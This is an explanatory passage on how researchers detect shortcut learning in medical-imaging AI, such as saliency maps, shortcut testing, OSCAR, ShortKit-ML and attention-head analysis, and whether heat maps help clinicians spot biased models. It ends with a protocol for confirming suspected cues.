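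According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but object to using them to judge its output for an individual patient. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a clinician gains from an explanation of a single image.

### What a saliency map shows

For images, that explanation is usually a saliency map, also called a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. The simplest kind measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. If f is the score and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's importance is the size of the gradient:

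importance of pixel i = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

Grad-CAM, another common method, works on a coarser scale. Near the end of the network, many feature detectors each produce a small grid showing where in the image they responded. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score depends on the detector that produced it, adds the grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. ResNet-50, a widely used network, produces seven-by-seven grids for an image 224 pixels square. Each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels, which could easily include both a small marker and the tip of a collarbone.

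Neither method measures how much the model relies on a cue. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the image, which may be quite different from the effect of painting out a whole marker.

A map also shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the model recognised there. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a highlighted kidney. A doctor recognises its shape, but the model may have responded to something else in the same place. They contrast this with patient records, where an explanation can pick out a high glucose level, which a doctor understands. Holm calls the problem with images the interpretability gap, and warns that clinicians will tend to fill it with whatever they themselves consider important.

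Suppose a map highlights the upper left side of a patient's chest, where there is both a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and a drain. A doctor may conclude that the model detected the collapse when it actually responded to the drain. A scanner's image style is even harder to spot because it covers the whole picture. The map might highlight the lungs only because the style is easiest to detect in their texture.

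Holm suggests adding text that names the feature the model used. This would close the gap only if the text were accurate, and researchers would still have to check that by changing the feature.

Rudin goes further, arguing that an explanation made after the fact must be wrong, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Holm replies that science often relies on simplified models. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of any real gas, but it helps people understand how gases behave. This seems right in general, but the ideal gas law has passed many tests against real gases, while a saliency map is usually presented without any test against the model it describes.

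*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also argues that approximate explanations can be useful. It cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they had saliency maps than when they had the black-box system alone. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the system's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones.

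Saliency maps do not always clearly improve doctors' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and the surgeons always saw the maps last, so practice could also have contributed to it.

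Both experiments measured whether maps help doctors with a model's ordinary errors. Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations. They also mention a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models, so a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that a model is sound.

### Varying what the model encodes

Brown and colleagues developed shortcut testing, which changes how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as age and checks whether the model's fairness changes too. The method does not use maps. Their steps for testing models that detect fluid around the lungs (effusion) were as follows.

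1. They chose age as the attribute and defined unfairness as the rate at which the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate changed with age. A score of 0 meant no trend, and a score of 0.01 meant a change of about 10% per decade of life.
2. They gave the network a second task, predicting age from the same internal features it used for the disease. One setting controlled how this task affected training. Positive values made the features carry more information about age, and negative values made them carry less.
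3. They trained 125 models, five at each of 25 settings.
4. They froze each model's features and trained a simple predictor of age on them. Its average error showed how strongly the model encoded age. The possible range ran from 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the average.
5. They calculated the correlation between the age error and the unfairness score across the models. A negative correlation meant that models that encoded more about age were less fair, which they took as the sign of a shortcut.

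They repeated this after removing some patients from the data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion, and applied the same method to the acne model described earlier.

| Condition and data | Age gap between patients with and without it | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | Yes |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Yes |
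| Effusion, link removed | About 0 | 0.116 | No |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | No |

The method responded to the planted change as it should, but it also showed that encoding alone reveals little. Among models that predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the data with the strengthened link.

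The acne result is less clear than the table suggests. Its correlation was not much weaker than the one for effusion in the original data, which Brown and colleagues counted as a shortcut. Statistical significance depends partly on how many models the researchers train, and the same correlation across twice as many acne models would have been significant. The size of the correlation is therefore more informative than whether it is significant, and the strong result for the altered data is much more convincing than the weak one for the original data.

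In a separate test, Brown and colleagues varied how strongly models for detecting an enlarged heart encoded race. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (the correlation was 0.469, positive this time because a higher score meant more encoding). Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original, so the developers could have chosen one of them without losing accuracy.

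In principle, the attribute could be a scanner or a chest drain. Model B from the earlier example flags every diseased patient with the cue and none without it, which is as unfair as a model can be. But researchers would have to name the cue in advance and know which patients had it. They would also have to retrain the model many times, which a hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't do. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, the method shows whether a way of training produces a shortcut, but not how large the shortcut's effect is.

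### Automated detection tools

Other tools are meant to find shortcuts with less effort or less prior knowledge. Researchers have mostly tested them on cues they had planted or named beforehand, which are easier to find than unknown ones.

#### Prediction depth

Researchers can attach a simple classifier to each layer of a network, as in the MedCLIP study, to predict the diagnosis from that layer's output. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which onward these predictions match the network's final one. Harder images have greater prediction depths, so an unexpectedly low depth for a difficult diagnosis may mean that the model used an easier cue.

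In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (2024), Boland, Goatman and colleagues combined prediction depth with a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ to find the layers where a shortcut appears. They report that a cue's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the model relied on it. A follow-up, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), compared models trained with and without planted cues that always matched the disease label. It reports the pattern described earlier, in which noise shows up in early layers and small, local cues mostly in later ones.

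This comparison requires a version of the model without the shortcut, which nobody has when the cue is unknown. A prediction that forms in the model's early layers is also ambiguous, because some signs of disease, such as a very large effusion, are easy to see and could be correctly recognised there.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that every part of the network contributed to the shortcut. Early layers mostly encoded the cue, while late layers mostly lost information about the features they should have used. A cue can still become readable at one layer when training has changed all of them, but these results make it less likely that developers could remove a shortcut by repairing a single layer.

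#### OSCAR

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* presents OSCAR, which turns saliency maps into a statistical test. It uses three models: the one under examination, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, in this case the patient's sex. OSCAR divides each image into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model. It then measures how strongly the examined model's ranking correlates with that of the sex-prediction model, controlling for the reference model's ranking. A high correlation suggests that the examined model uses the same regions as the sex-prediction model.

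The researchers named sex in advance and created its link with disease by choosing the training images. Of 10,000 chest X-rays, 4,975 came from women with effusion and 4,975 from men without it. Only the other 50 broke this pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the image. For brain scans of patients with and without Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89. In the X-ray models, the correlation fell towards zero as the researchers added training images that broke the pattern.

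How strongly a model's features encoded sex was again a poor guide to shortcut learning. With one type of network, a simple classifier could recognise sex almost as well from the balanced X-ray model's features (AUC 0.909) as from the skewed model's (AUC 0.924).

The researchers also tried to correct the models by reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR linked to sex. Accuracy in the worst-performing of the four combinations of sex and disease rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one X-ray model and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in the other. In a similar test on photographs of faces, one model improved from 20.8% to 74.8%. The researchers suggest that effusion appears in different places in different X-rays, and that signs of sex are spread across the chest. Either would limit what a map of regions can achieve.

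OSCAR needs enough discordant patients to train its reference model. The early COVID-19 collections had none, so OSCAR could not have helped there. Where such patients are available, testing the model on them is a simpler way to detect the problem. These X-ray models' low accuracy in the worst group had already revealed it before anyone calculated a correlation. OSCAR helps by suggesting which part of the image to investigate.

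#### ShortKit-ML

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors that examine a model's internal features, and counted how many raised an alarm. Twelve were first tested on artificial data with a planted difference between two groups. Five raised an alarm when the difference was weak, and eight when it was strong. But three of the 12 also raised an alarm every time there was no difference, so probably only two of the five had really detected the weak one. Requiring seven alarms eliminated the false positives but also meant missing weak signals.

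They then looked for sex, age and race in the features of models applied to real chest X-rays. In Stanford's data, six to eight of the 13 detectors found sex, depending on the model. Without the three unreliable detectors, the count was three to five out of 10. In a second hospital's data, two or three out of 10 detectors found sex, and the count was two out of 10 for age and race.

Even these lower counts may be too high. A fourth detector, based on frequency, also raised constant false alarms when the artificial data had 512 features per image, the largest number tested. It was among the detectors that responded most often to the real X-rays, and at least one of the models had 768 features per image.

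A more basic limitation is that the detectors test for information about sex, age or race that remains after accounting for the diagnosis. A sound model could easily contain some, since men's and women's chests look different on an X-ray. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it, so their count is best treated as a reason for further tests.

#### A component that attends to text

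Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, came closest to finding a cue that nobody had planted or named. They studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to determine how much information it takes from each patch. They searched all 144 heads for unusual behaviour and found one that could place more than a third of its attention on a single patch containing text in the corner of a chest X-ray.

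They then defined a measure for this cue and applied it to 200 COVID-19 X-rays. In 123 of them (62%), the head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the image. When they painted over the corner with matching texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in those images and hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that the text attracted the head's attention.

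The head's response to the text is not evidence of a shortcut. The network had been trained on everyday photographs but not yet on X-rays, so the head could not have learned to associate the text with a disease. It may simply respond to small areas of high contrast.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi next disabled the same head in a version trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the text and in 5.2% of the others. When they disabled three heads, it changed in 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so disabling the heads did not detectably affect the images with the suspected problem more than the others.

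They conclude that the network must store the text information in many other places, and that only inspection can find such a problem. That is possible, but the text may also have had little or no effect on the diagnosis. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they used the painted-over images to measure only attention, not diagnoses. Running the diagnostic model on those images would have been a much better test. Painting out the text removes it from every head, so this test would work even if the network stored the information in many places.

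They also trained the network further on 200 X-rays and found that the head still focused on the corner in 98.4% of the affected images. They take this as a sign that training may reinforce the shortcut. However, the share of affected images rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images, and such a short training run may have barely changed the head.

### Whether clinicians notice

If explanations helped doctors recognise shortcuts, a trial could rely on the doctors taking part to report them. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

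Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

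Each participant first assessed two cases without AI. They then saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heat maps. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heat maps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

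Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit. Participants with heat maps still did much worse than without AI; the confidence interval for their loss was 4.9 to 13.2 points.

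This was a fairly easy test of whether clinicians can spot a shortcut, because the highlighted bones were outside the lungs, whereas a chest drain lies in the same area as the disease and a scanner's style has no particular location. However, the participants were not radiologists and saw only three biased predictions each. A specialist who used the same model for months might notice a pattern.

This pattern could be hard to see in a trial because the shortcut would usually give the right answer. At the example hospital, only 10% of patients are discordant. Suppose clinicians with heat maps gained 4.4 points in accuracy on the other 90% and lost 9.1 points on the discordant patients. Their overall accuracy would rise by about 3 points, so the trial would show a benefit, and each clinician would have little reason to suspect the model.

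Researchers therefore shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that there is no shortcut, or assume that showing clinicians heat maps makes a trial safe. It makes more sense to assign the search for cues to people who can examine hundreds of maps together, compare the model's errors and ask for further tests. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by reviewing a model's errors.

### From a suspected cue to a confirmed one

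Inspection and controlled tests are most useful in sequence. Inspection suggests cues that researchers might not have thought of, and tests that change the cue show whether the model relies on them. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, followed up their heat maps by swapping markers between X-rays.

The tests are necessary because inspection can flag cues the model ignores and miss cues it uses. A heat map may highlight a ruler that has no effect on the model's output, or look reasonable when the model is relying on a chest drain. A suspicious result is a reason to test a cue, but a cue that doctors already have grounds to suspect should stay on the list even if inspection finds nothing.

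Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*. In that paper, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed work published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 papers in detail.

Before a trial begins or during its silent phase, researchers could inspect the model, ask radiologists and technicians what the highlighted areas have in common, and add the plausible cues to the trial's protocol. They could then choose a test for each cue from those described earlier.

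Researchers could easily test whether the model relies on the corner text that Muhumuza and Kalenzi found. They could take 200 X-rays with such text, paint it out, and record how often the diagnosis changed. They would also paint over an equally large area without text in each original X-ray, to see how many changes the editing itself caused. If removing the text changed 30 diagnoses and the control edit changed 4, the model would clearly rely on the text, and the trial should report its results separately for patients whose X-rays have the text and those whose X-rays don't.

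If no diagnosis changed in the 200 images, the true rate of change in similar X-rays would probably be below about 1.5%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If the model's scores also barely changed, the researchers could reasonably drop the text from the list, even though the attention head still attended to it.
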